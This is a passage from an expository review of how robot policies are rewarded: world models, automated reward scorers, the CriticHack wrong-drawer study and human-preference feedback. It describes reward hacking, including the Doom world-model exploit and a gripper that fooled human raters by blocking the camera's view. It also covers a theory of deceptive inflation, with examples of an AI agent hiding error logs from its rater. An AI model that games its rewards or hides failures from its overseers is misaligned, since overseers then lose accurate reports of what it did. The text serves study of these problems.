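Companies now claim that transfer works for much harder tasks than balancing. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs a real task as a simulation, varies it thousands of times and trains policies there. According to the company, these policies learn complex manipulation with no real-world training data and then run reliably for hours on several kinds of robot. The system still relies on real-world data, however, because it builds each simulation from recordings of the physical task, including demonstrations.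 World Labs is reporting on its own product, a week after buying the company that developed it, so its claim of reliability needs independent trials. A very high success rate would show that the simulated physics was good enough, but it would not show whether the reward was good enough too.

### Learned world models

Writing a simulator for cloth, cables or crumpled wrappers is difficult. A world model, a neural network trained to predict what follows an action, avoids the problem by learning from recordings. The network takes the current camera images and an action and generates the next images. It repeats this with the generated images and the next action until it has produced a whole episode, so an error in one step becomes part of the input to the next.

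World models of this kind also lack one of the main advantages of a physics simulator, exact object positions. They produce video, so a person or another model has to watch it and decide whether the robot succeeded.

A well-known exploit of a world model comes from the video game Doom. Dharna and colleagues describe how Ha and Schmidhuber trained one network to compress frames of the game and another to predict what would happen next. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this imitation of the game, where monsters throw fireballs at the player. The controller learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from shooting at all in some episodes and made fireballs disappear as they began to form. Neither tactic works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a policy succeeds by reaching states unlike those in the training recordings, where the model's predictions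 are wrong.

They also pointed out that their controller could read the prediction network's internal state, which is like letting a player look at the game's memory. Withholding that state would have removed some of the information the exploit could use. It would not have corrected the predictions, and a controller that received only the images might still have found the same movements by chance.

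### Predicted and real success

Robotics researchers now use world models heavily to estimate how well a finished policy will do before anyone runs it on a robot. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes the usual test of these estimates. Researchers measure the success rates of several policies both on the real robot and inside the world model, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of rates. A correlation of 1 means the predicted rates rise in a straight line with the real ones.

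Recent papers report high correlations, but what those correlations mean depends on the study design. *RoboScape* (2025) and *DreamTrue* (2026) compare the world model with a physics simulator, so their correlations measure how well one simulation imitates another. *PlayWorld* (2026), *ProWorld* (2026) and *Physical Canvas* (2026) use real robots. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) also uses real robots and reports the highest correlation, but it gives the world model a fixed list of the policy's actions. The policy therefore never reacts to the generated images and cannot steer the model into unfamiliar states. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) uses the more demanding closed-loop test, in which the policy picks each action based on images the model has just generated.

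| Study | Design | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboScape* | Successive versions of one policy on a lifting task, 100 runs each | Simulator | 0.95 |
| *DreamTrue* | 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty | Simulator | 0.94 (ranks) |
| *PlayWorld* | 20 real and 50 predicted runs per policy | Real robot | 0.88 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 policy–task pairs | Real robot | 0.95 |
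| *Physical Canvas* | 3 policies on 4 tasks, in batches of 20 scenes | Real robot | 0.89 (mean over tasks) |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, 90 sessions each, fixed actions | Real robot | 0.98 |

A model's predicted success rates can correlate strongly with real ones and still be far off. If a model added 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate, the correlation would be perfect. *ProWorld* shows a milder case. Before its training data included failures, the best-fit line through its results gave a policy with no real successes a success rate of about 18%. Adding failures lowered this to about 11%, while the correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95.

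Learned world models tend to err in the robot's favour. The baseline model in *DreamTrue* generated videos of completed tasks when the grasp had failed. Further training on the effects of different actions reduced the average error in success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested three policies on three tasks and found that both of its world models made the tasks easier than in reality, though it had only five real runs for each policy and task. A likely cause is that robot recordings contain many more successes than failures, so a network learns that a gripper closing near a cup usually ends up holding it.

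Accuracy on one task also doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested six world models on a humanoid that swept up trash and collected clothes, and which model was most accurate depended on the task and on what was measured. In *Physical Canvas*, training the model to predict the state of objects as well as images raised the mean correlation from 0.60 to 0.89. Most of the gain came from the test tube and block tasks, and the Rubik's Cube task hardly improved.

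These figures come from scoring finished policies, which run into the model's errors only by accident. Training a policy inside the model is a harsher test, because any error that turns a failed grasp into a predicted success also raises the reward, so training steers the policy toward such errors. One world model is like one sampled table in the cup example, where the team always found a policy that scored 10 and then averaged 5. A correlation of 0.95 across ordinary policies is therefore weak evidence of how accurately the model would score a policy trained in it for a million imagined episodes. To measure that, a team would have to train a policy in the model, run it on the robot and compare its predicted and actual success rates.

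## Automated scoring of robot behaviour

Training requires a numerical score for each episode, whether the episode was filmed by a camera or generated as video by a learned world model. One training run can take thousands of episodes, so teams automate the scoring. They write rules based on the robot's sensor readings, train small classifiers on a single task, or use large models that compare a video with an instruction. All of these scorers produce some false positives. A false positive only inflates the result of a one-off test a little, but during training it makes the robot repeat the wrongly rewarded behaviour more often.

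### Hand-written rules

A hand-written rule compares sensor readings, or a few measurements from an image, with thresholds that a programmer chose, and usually outputs 1 or 0. QT-Opt's comparison of two pictures of the bin was one such rule. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) calls such rules fragile and cites one that confirms an object's placement by tracking coloured pixels in part of the camera image.

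Gumbsch and colleagues still needed a rule for one of their own experiments, in which a real arm holds a lid and has to put it on a pot. An episode counts as a success if the hand ends within 2.5 cm of a target point in each horizontal direction and within 3.5 cm of it vertically. The rule uses no measurement of the lid or the pot, so an episode would still count if the arm dropped the lid and then moved its empty hand to the target. They report no such case, but rules typically produce false positives this way, because the programmer measures something that normally accompanies success but can also occur without it. The scale under the litter arm's bin has the same weakness.

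### Success classifiers

A success classifier, like HIL-SERL's, takes camera images and outputs a yes or no, or a probability of success. It typically gives a false positive when a scene looks like the labelled successes but differs in a way the labelled failures didn't cover, such as a crooked memory card.

Even a low rate of false positives can do harm early in training, when real successes are scarce. Suppose the policy succeeds once in 100 episodes, and the classifier accepts every success and 2% of failures. In 10,000 episodes, it would accept 100 successes and 198 failures, so about two-thirds of the rewarded episodes would be failures. If the policy reached 50% success and the classifier's error rate stayed the same, only about 2% of rewarded episodes would be failures. But the error rate may rise, because training can also make the kind of failure the classifier accepts more common.

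### Vision-language reward models

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on large collections of images and text so that it can answer questions about pictures. When used as a reward model, it takes frames from an episode and a text instruction as input, so one model can score many tasks without new labels for each.

Automated scorers differ in what they output. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained three scorers from the same base model. The first compares two frames and outputs +1 if the later frame is closer to the goal and −1 if it is further away. The second estimates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the third outputs 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

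Wu and colleagues labelled each frame by its position in the video, so a frame 40% of the way through a successful video got a progress label of 0.4. This avoids labelling by hand, but it treats time as progress, even when the robot pauses. The trained progress model matched the label exactly 13.9% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing among the eleven values, and came within 0.2 about half the time. A noisy reward can still be useful if better behaviour scores higher on average, and policies trained on the model's scores did improve on their starting point, both in simulation and on four real tasks.

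The typical false positive for these models is an episode that looks like the task but doesn't complete it. The robot may have picked up the object without delivering it, or performed the right action on the wrong object.

### RoboReward

Most recorded robot data shows robots succeeding, so a reward model has few failures to learn from. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) creates examples of failure from recordings of success. It starts with Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot, and keeps the videos but changes the instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf and a complete failure at cleaning the pot. It also cuts successful videos short, before the task is complete. It then adds RoboArena, a set of real attempts by robot policies that people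 had graded.

Scores run from 1, for no progress towards the goal, to 5, for meeting every requirement. A score of 4 means the robot missed one minor requirement. The team chose graded scores after finding in simulation that policies improved much less with a learned yes-or-no reward than with learned progress scores. They then trained two models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 45,072 scored episodes.

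Their benchmark, RoboRewardBench, contains 2,831 episodes with scores that people checked. Lee and colleagues ran 22 models on it and measured the average distance between predicted and correct scores. The 8-billion-parameter model did best, with an average error of 0.665 points. GPT-5 mini followed at 0.691, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, came eleventh at 0.906. The general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is already old. Without the relabelled and shortened videos, the 4-billion-parameter model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.45.

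An average error weights overrated failures and underrated successes equally, but a policy can hack the reward only by exploiting overrated failures.

The team also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with rewards from either a person or a model. Each figure below is a success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel (%) | Opening a drawer (%) |
|---|---|---|
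| None (starting policy) | 5 | 10 |
| Person | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

The arm clearly learned something from RoboReward's scores. It is harder to judge how far those scores fall short of a person's, because the gaps are five successes on one task and two on the other, which could be chance. The comparison is also uneven because the person gave only success or failure, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5. The table counts only successes, so it doesn't show what the trained arm did in the other episodes.

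### A rising score with no successes

Scoring with a general-purpose model avoids the work of adapting one to robot data, but a robot can learn to earn reward from such a model without completing its task. Gumbsch and colleagues used Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, without adapting it, to score a simulated arm that had to put a nut on a peg. The model's yes-or-no answers about whether the arm had succeeded were the only reward. During training, the predicted reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

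The model's errors on the same task help to explain this. The team tested the model on clips from three successful demonstrations. The model accepted 5.3% of the clips showing the task still unfinished but only 0.6% of those showing the nut on the peg, so a policy could earn more reward by never finishing the task.

The experiment exaggerates the usual danger because the team queried the model at every step to make the effect easy to see. In their main experiments, they queried it once, at the end of each episode, which gives a policy fewer chances to collect false positives. The unadapted model still trained weak policies. On a can-moving task, it judged 26.1% of the clips showing an unfinished task to be successes, often as soon as the arm picked up the can.

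Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction before training starts. The scorer judges clips of every length from a few demonstrations. A second vision-language model then looks at some of the mistakes and proposes a new instruction, which replaces the old one if it raises

(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted)

Because the second term has a small weight, the scorer may miss many successes as long as it stops accepting failures. The team ran this search ten times, for 100 rounds each, and kept the best instruction. On the can task, false positives fell to zero, and the share of finished clips accepted fell from 100% to 68.8%. Policies trained with the new instructions generally did better in simulation. On the real lid task, they matched policies trained with the hand-position rule.

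Some of the new instructions are odd. One told the scorer to check that a box was off the table, although the task was only to close it, and another described a blue stick as red. They worked because they suited the way the scorer responded to those particular videos, and Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that the method could overfit if the scene changes. The test clips also never show the robot handling the wrong object, because every failure among them is the unfinished part of a successful demonstration. A false-positive rate of zero on these clips is therefore no evidence that the scorer would reject that mistake.

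### The same episode in other words

Demo2Reward can improve a scorer by rewording the instruction only because the scores depend so much on wording, which is itself a fault. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, measured this dependence on 2,390 real-robot episodes, with about nine paraphrases of the instruction per episode. Some paraphrases used synonyms, some rearranged the sentence, and others replaced an action with a description of its result, or the reverse. Three language models checked that the meaning had not changed.

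Scores again ran from 1 to 5. The team treated 1 and 2 as failure and 4 and 5 as success, then counted how many episodes received both verdicts under different wordings. With the action-to-result paraphrases, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave both verdicts on 61% of episodes, GPT-5.1 on 30%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 16%, and the two RoboReward models on 9% and 11%. This comparison favours RoboReward somewhat, because the episodes come from RoboRewardBench and the RoboReward models trained on other data from the same collection. Larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones from the same family.

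In a further test, each model was asked to pick the best of 20 episodes. Models that contradicted themselves more often tended to pick worse episodes, with a correlation of 0.88 across 11 models. But the smaller RoboReward model, which had the fewest contradictions, picked slightly worse episodes than Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Jeung and colleagues did not train any policies. In training, a team normally keeps one instruction throughout, so a robot cannot exploit a paraphrase. But the team may happen to choose a wording under which some failure scores 5. Averaging scores over several paraphrases reduced the contradictions but required more queries. Training a small model with a penalty for inconsistent scores cut its contradictions from 20% to 6% on the hardest paraphrases. They did not compare it with a model trained without the penalty, so the extra training may explain part of the gain.

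### The wrong drawer

The drawer task mentioned earlier comes from *CriticHack*, a preprint of October 2026 about policies that train on a reward model that looks accurate. The preprint's main subject is Robometer, which takes eight frames from an episode and the instruction, and outputs a probability of success for the last frame. (It also outputs a separate progress estimate.)

A simulated arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the arm fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further, the episode counts as a wrong-object failure. Scoring uses the simulator's record of the drawers, so it does not depend on the reward model.

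The starting policy was trained on demonstrations. Each run then trained it with reinforcement learning for 5,040 episodes and tested it on 512 fixed starting conditions. Training with Robometer as the reward raised successes by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-object failures by 10.9. The control runs instead used the simulator's completion signal, which measures how far the middle drawer is open. In those runs, successes rose by 13.9 points, and wrong-object failures rose by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. After three more runs with each reward, the estimated difference in wrong-object failures between the two rewards was 8.3 ± 3.3 points.

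The team then ran policies from the simulation on a real arm without further training, using a copy of the cabinet at the same scale. The table gives the rates before and after training. The last row shows a repair, discussed below.

| Reward used in training | Success, simulated (%) | Wrong object, simulated (%) | Success, real (%) | Wrong object, real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
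| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Robometer with its published recipe | 22.9 | 25.2 | – | – |
| RoboReward 8B | 23.1 | 25.7 | – | – |
| Simulator's completion signal | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 31.3 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 10.8 |

Each real-robot figure comes from 120 trials. Training on Robometer raised successes from 13 to 21 and wrong-object failures, in which the arm opened the wrong drawer, from 10 to 29. The increase in successes could be chance, but the increase in wrong-object failures is too large for that.

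Robometer's recommended recipe is different. It subtracts a point per step, adds the progress estimate and ends the episode once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer episodes, that threshold ended 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. The wrong-object failures also ended sooner, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. Because each step subtracts a point, episodes with the wrong drawer usually scored higher than those with the right one.

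### Why Robometer looked accurate

A team choosing a reward model would probably check whether it scores successful episodes above failed ones. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Robometer reached 0.85 on the starting policy's episodes.

That figure combines two very different ones. Of the 424 failures, 352 involved neither drawer opening far enough to count, and Robometer scored successes above these 91.4% of the time. The other 72 were wrong-object failures, and there the figure was 53.9%, barely better than a coin toss. The overall score is the weighted average:

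(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

The easy failures hide the hard ones because there are five times as many of them.

The same recordings were also scored against different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, the scores fell to almost nothing. When it named the top drawer, episodes that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one. Robometer can detect that a robot is opening a drawer, but its scores hardly depend on which drawer the instruction names. RoboReward 8B had the same problem.

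### Why both outcomes grew

*CriticHack* explains the result with a standard formula. Suppose that training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward for an episode, and π₀ is the starting policy. The KL term measures how far the new policy's episodes have drifted from the starting policy's. A large β makes drifting expensive, so optimisation is weak. The best solution reweights the episodes that the starting policy already produces. An episode τ with reward r(τ) gets the new probability

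π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β)

Adding up all the episodes with a given outcome c, such as opening the wrong drawer, gives that outcome's new frequency:

p(c) = p₀(c) · E[exp(r/β) | c] / E[exp(r/β)]

Both averages are over the starting policy's episodes. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula becomes

p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · (1 + (E[r | c] − E[r])/β)

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more frequent when its mean reward is above the average for all episodes, even if successful episodes score higher.

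On the drawer task, the starting policy's wrong-object failures had a mean reward of 0.61, its successes 0.64 and all of its episodes 0.32. The differences from the average are

- wrong object: 0.61 − 0.32 = +0.29
- success: 0.64 − 0.32 = +0.32

The shares of successes and wrong-object failures should both grow, at nearly the same relative rate. The share of other failures, whose mean score works out to about 0.18, has to shrink. As a rough illustration, if β is 1 and every episode scores exactly the mean for its outcome, successes go from 17.2% to 23.2%, wrong-object failures from 14.1% to 18.4%, and other failures from 68.8% to about 58%.

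Using the actual spread of scores and a β that matched the reward gained in training, the formula predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. The average increases across the eight Robometer runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points, respectively. The formula was right about the direction of both changes but underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures, perhaps because it can only change how often existing behaviours occur, whereas training also creates new ones.

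Stronger optimisation can be worse, because the highest scores then matter more than the mean scores. In separate experiments, the policy could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns, each steering the arm differently. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 episodes, and successes fell from 12 to 4. A team watching the success rate would then notice that something was wrong.

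### A check before training

The formula needs only the starting policy's episodes, so a team can apply it before spending anything on training. The check has four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each episode as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every episode with the reward model under consideration.
4. Reject the reward model if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the episodes they compete with.

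On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other kind of episode, so these failures are compared with the average for all episodes. The check used at most 512 episodes, about a tenth of a training run.

A second task tested the idea better because the predictions were recorded in advance. A simulated arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red beside it. The starting policy picked a cube largely by its position. Stacking the decoy therefore meant not stacking the target, and the check had to compare the two cubes' scores.

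The reward model Robometer gave higher scores when the robot took the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube stood there. As a result, the robot learned the right task or the wrong one depending on where the cubes stood. With the decoy in the higher-scoring position, stacking it scored 0.67 on average, and stacking the target scored 0.55. The authors predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in this arrangement, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. They predicted no increase with the cubes swapped, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero. Their prediction also held for a third arrangement, in which the decoy was sometimes blue.

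The check made the right prediction in all nine studies, seven of them before training. One team ran all nine on two tasks, so they are weaker evidence than nine independent tests. The fourth step also takes judgment. With the cubes swapped, stacking the decoy scored 0.52, compared with an average of 0.34 for all episodes. If the team had used the drawer task's comparison there, the check would have rejected a reward that worked.

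### Repairing the reward

Training more gently only slows the growth in wrong-object failures. *CriticHack* addresses them by changing the reward model's input. After each simulated episode, the software returns every object that the instruction does not name to its starting position, then renders the eight frames again and gives them to the same Robometer. If the arm opened the upper drawer when the instruction didn't name it, the new frames show the arm beside a cabinet where that drawer hasn't moved.

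On the drawer task, re-rendering the frames with the objects moved back lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27. The mean score of successes stayed at 0.61. Policies trained on the re-rendered reward did as well as those trained on the simulator's completion signal. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, wrong stacks disappeared and successes rose from 19% to 82%. Re-rendering the frames without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back.

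A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, did badly. It denied reward to 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes because they had also nudged another drawer by more than that. After training on this rule, the policy succeeded in 25 of 512 episodes.

Re-rendering requires a simulator that can restore a recorded scene, so a team training on real hardware can't use it. And although re-rendering removes the reward for disturbing the wrong object, it doesn't add a penalty. If the litter arm threw away the mug, the software would put the mug back on the table before scoring, so binning it wouldn't change the arm's score.

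The team also tried a success classifier trained on 384 labelled drawer episodes. Three-quarters of the episodes came from policies the team had trained on earlier rewards, so they included failures that training tends to produce. The classifier gave wrong-object failures a below-average score. Training policies on it raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, and adding Robometer's score to the reward did not help further. The small classifier, with the right failures in its training data, was a better reward than the large general model, although it works for only one task.

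### Where the evidence stops

*CriticHack* covers two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and its hardware trials cover only the drawer. Both tasks depend on telling objects apart by position or colour, a known weakness of vision-language models. It is unknown how often Robometer would cause this problem in an ordinary workshop.

The check is also limited to failures that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already produces. The drawer policy opened the wrong drawer in one episode out of seven before any reinforcement learning, so the failure was easy to find. An exploit that first emerges during training, such as the hide-and-seek agents' box surfing, would not appear in the episodes that the check examines.

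On real hardware, no simulator records which drawer moved, so a person has to label the episodes in the second step by watching the videos. This is manageable for a check of a few hundred episodes, but the reward model was supposed to make it unnecessary to label all 5,040 episodes of a training run by hand.

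## Human judgement as a reward signal

A person watching the drawer trials could see at once which drawer the arm had opened, which Robometer mostly failed to detect. But people are slow and expensive, so roboticists try to get as much training as they can from each judgement. They collect these judgements in three main forms.

A success label is a yes-or-no judgement of whether a whole episode succeeded. Labelling suits almost any task and takes little skill. In the RoboReward trials, policies trained on a person's labels performed better than those trained on either reward model's scores. However, one label covers thousands of motor commands and doesn't show which of them caused the outcome.

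Asking a rater to choose between two clips works for tasks with no clear point of completion, such as walking gracefully. The rater may find it easier to pick the better attempt than to grade either one.

In a correction, a person takes over the robot during the episode, as in HIL-SERL. This supplies an action for every moment the person is in control, but it requires a skilled operator at the controls while the robot runs.

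### Turning choices into a reward

A choice only ranks two clips, whereas reinforcement learning needs numbers. The usual way to get them is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If R_A and R_B are the total rewards over clips A and B, the formula gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose clip A shows the litter arm dropping a wrapper into the bin, and clip B shows the wrapper landing on the floor. A reward model that gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1 predicts that people will choose A with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 73%. This probability depends only on the gap between the totals, so adding 100 to both would not change it. If people choose A nine times out of ten, the gap of 1 is too small, and a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, would match their choices. Training adjusts the reward model to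 better fit people's choices across all the recorded pairs at once.

The formula treats it as nearly impossible for a rater to choose an option with a much lower reward, so one careless mistake can shift the rewards a lot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) dealt with this by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. This changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05, which never goes above 95%.

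### Backflips and a false grasp

Christiano and colleagues used this method to train simulated robots when most learning from human feedback involved much simpler tasks. The policy trained on the reward model's current scores. Meanwhile, the software picked pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and people chose the better clip in each pair. The reward model then learned from the new choices, and the cycle repeated.

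Policies trained on 700 human choices per task did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as policies trained on the true reward. Each choice took three to five seconds, so 700 took between 35 minutes and an hour. Each task's human-feedback result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers gave the feedback on two of the tasks. The team also used about 900 choices to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a skill with no ready-made reward.

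People had to keep choosing throughout training. When the team collected all the choices at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policies exploited the rest. In the video game Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. (The choices in this test came from the game's own score rather than from people.)

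New choices from raters don't help if the raters can't see what went wrong. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that had to grasp an object. It learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Movements that ended in the camera's line of sight won more choices, so training made them more common, without the policy needing a plan to deceive anyone. The researchers fixed this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth.

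A person watching a video also can't see how much force a robot applies. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from the simulated robots' standard rewards. This does little harm in a simulator, but a real gripper can crush a cup while appearing to hold it gently.

### RECAP

A more recent method, RECAP, combines success labels with corrections on real robots. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence used it to train two-armed robots to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Before it practises a task with RECAP, the policy learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks, then from demonstrations of the task itself.

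The robot then attempts the task, sometimes with an operator ready to take over, and a person labels each episode a success or a failure. The label sets the reward:

- −1 for every step before the last
- 0 for the last step of a successful episode
- a large negative number for the last step of a failed episode

In a successful episode, the rewards from any moment onwards add up to minus the number of steps remaining. A second network, the value function, learns to predict this sum from the camera images and the instruction, which turns the episode's single label into an estimate at every step. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee, at the wrong angle. The robot fails only later, when it tries to insert the portafilter, but a good value function's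 prediction would drop at the grasp.

RECAP judges each action by comparing the value function's predictions before and 50 steps after it. Write V for the predicted sum of rewards. The advantage of the action is

A = V(50 steps later) − V(now) − 50

If the value function predicts 300 steps to go, and 220 after another 50, the advantage is −220 + 300 − 50 = +30, meaning that the robot has saved 30 steps. If it predicts 270 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −20. (The actual system rescales these numbers.)

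The software labels roughly the best 40% of the robot's own actions "Advantage: positive" and the rest "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on both kinds and takes the label as part of its input. When deployed, it always receives the positive label. RECAP labels every human correction positive, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts make good corrections, though they acknowledge that the quality varies and that corrections do little to improve speed. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes.

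RECAP's reward is thus only partly hidden, because the policy observes a one-word summary of it during training.

The table shows how much experience each task took and how much the policy improved over the version trained on demonstrations. A round is one cycle of collecting attempts and retraining.

| Task | Time limit (seconds) | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
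| T-shirts and shorts | 200 | 300 in each of 2 rounds | None | 50% more items folded per hour |
| Varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt | 500 | 450 | 287 | More than twice as many per hour |
| Double espresso | 200 | 414 | 429 | More than twice as many per hour |
| Box assembly | 600 | 600 in each of 2 rounds | 360 in each round | Twice as many per hour, after a drop in the first round |
| One orange T-shirt, collar up | 200 | About 1,000 | 658 | 97% success |

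Failures fell by about half on the varied laundry and the espresso, and success rates passed 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

The orange T-shirt experiment tested whether labels could remove one specific mistake, folding the shirt with its collar face down. According to the main text, the result came from reinforcement learning without any corrections, but an appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for this experiment. The results for T-shirts and shorts are better evidence of what labels can do alone.

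The success rates in these results also came from human raters. If raters consistently missed some fault, attempts with that fault would earn reward in training and count as successes in the evaluation. Some of the work did get another test, because a factory used the boxes to pack chocolates.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a single general model, the successor to the company's separate RECAP-trained models, matches their success rates and sometimes works faster. It learned partly from episodes recorded during RECAP training, with notes on the speed and quality of each. Human judgement therefore still shapes the model, and faults that RECAP's raters missed could carry over. In October, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced that outside developers could apply to fine-tune the company's latest models on their own data.

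### Agreement and cost

Several teams have measured how often people agree about robot videos. In *PROVE* (2026), a second annotator relabelled 1,000 simulated episodes and agreed with the first on 95.4% of them. People disagreed more when choosing between clips. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators picked the better of two videos, and all three agreed on 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80% in another, which works out to about 86% agreement between any two annotators. Two-thirds of the pairs showed two successes or two failures, so the annotators often had to judge finer points such as smoothness.

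Longer videos are harder to judge consistently. In *RoboGaze* (2026), people checked each of 914 robot clips twice for failures. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for clips of more than 80 seconds. An espresso attempt under RECAP can last 200 seconds, but deciding only whether there is coffee in the cup is easier than looking for every failure.

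Clear grading rules may help raters agree. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers sorted 908 successful episodes into high, medium and low quality, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.85. They spread the work over 15 days to limit fatigue.

Short clips are cheap to label. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 choices between clips of video games took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Whole robot episodes take much longer. Watching RECAP's 843 espresso attempts at normal speed would take up to 47 hours, plus the time operators spent making corrections. *PROVE*'s main annotator saved time by judging from the starting scene and the final camera frames, and replaying the episode only when the result was unclear. An annotator who looks only at the final frames may miss something the robot did earlier in the episode.

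High agreement does not prove that the raters are right. If the gripper blocks the camera, two raters may both mistake what they see for a successful grasp, and measuring agreement won't reveal the error. Shared errors like this are easier for a policy to exploit than random slips, which add noise to the reward without favouring any particular wrong behaviour.

### When the rater sees only part of the scene

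Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. They assume that the rater sees an observation of each episode, such as a video or a log, and forms a belief about what really happened. The rater then values the episode at its average worth across all the possibilities:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

Here s is the actual episode, o(s) is what the rater sees of it, and G(s′) is the true worth of a possible episode s′. B is the probability the rater assigns to s′ after seeing o(s). The rater chooses between episodes according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with G_obs in place of the total reward. But the learning algorithm treats the choices as if the rater had seen each episode in full. Given unlimited choices from the rater, it finds the policy with the highest average G_obs, which is the policy that looks best to the rater.

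Suppose the litter arm can put a wrapper in the bin or push it behind the bin, where the camera can't see it. A wrapper in the bin is worth 10, one left on the table is worth 0, and one behind the bin is worth −2 because someone has to fish it out. When the table is clear, the rater is 90% sure that the wrapper is in the bin and values the episode at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−2) = 8.8.

The arm puts the wrapper in the bin in seven attempts out of ten and leaves it on the table in the other three. Pushing the wrapper behind the bin always works.

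| Policy | True average worth | Average worth to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Try to bin the wrapper | 7 | 6.16 |
| Push it behind the bin | −2 | 8.8 |

Training on this rater's choices would teach the arm to hide the wrapper.

No amount of suspicion from the rater would teach the arm to use the bin. Hiding the wrapper scores higher than binning it whenever the rater prefers a clear table to a littered one, because hiding clears the table more reliably. If the rater were suspicious enough to prefer the littered table, the arm would learn to leave the wrapper where it was. A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved could judge it correctly, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

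Their main theorem covers cases where the policy that looks best to the rater is not the best one. It assumes that the same episode always produces the same observation. Compared with the best policy, the one that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better than the best one and the rater overestimates it by more. Hiding the wrapper is an example. In overjustification, the policy does worse than the best one but the rater underestimates it by less. An arm that held every wrapper up to the camera before binning it would be overjustifying if the reassurance wasn't worth the delay.

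The paper's examples involve software rather than robots. In one, an AI agent hides error messages from the log that the rater reads, and in another it fills the log with unnecessary detail. The theorem describes the policy that training would find with unlimited data, so it doesn't estimate how often a real robot would discover such a trick. The 2017 gripper shows that a simulated robot trained with human raters can discover one.

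### Giving the rater more information

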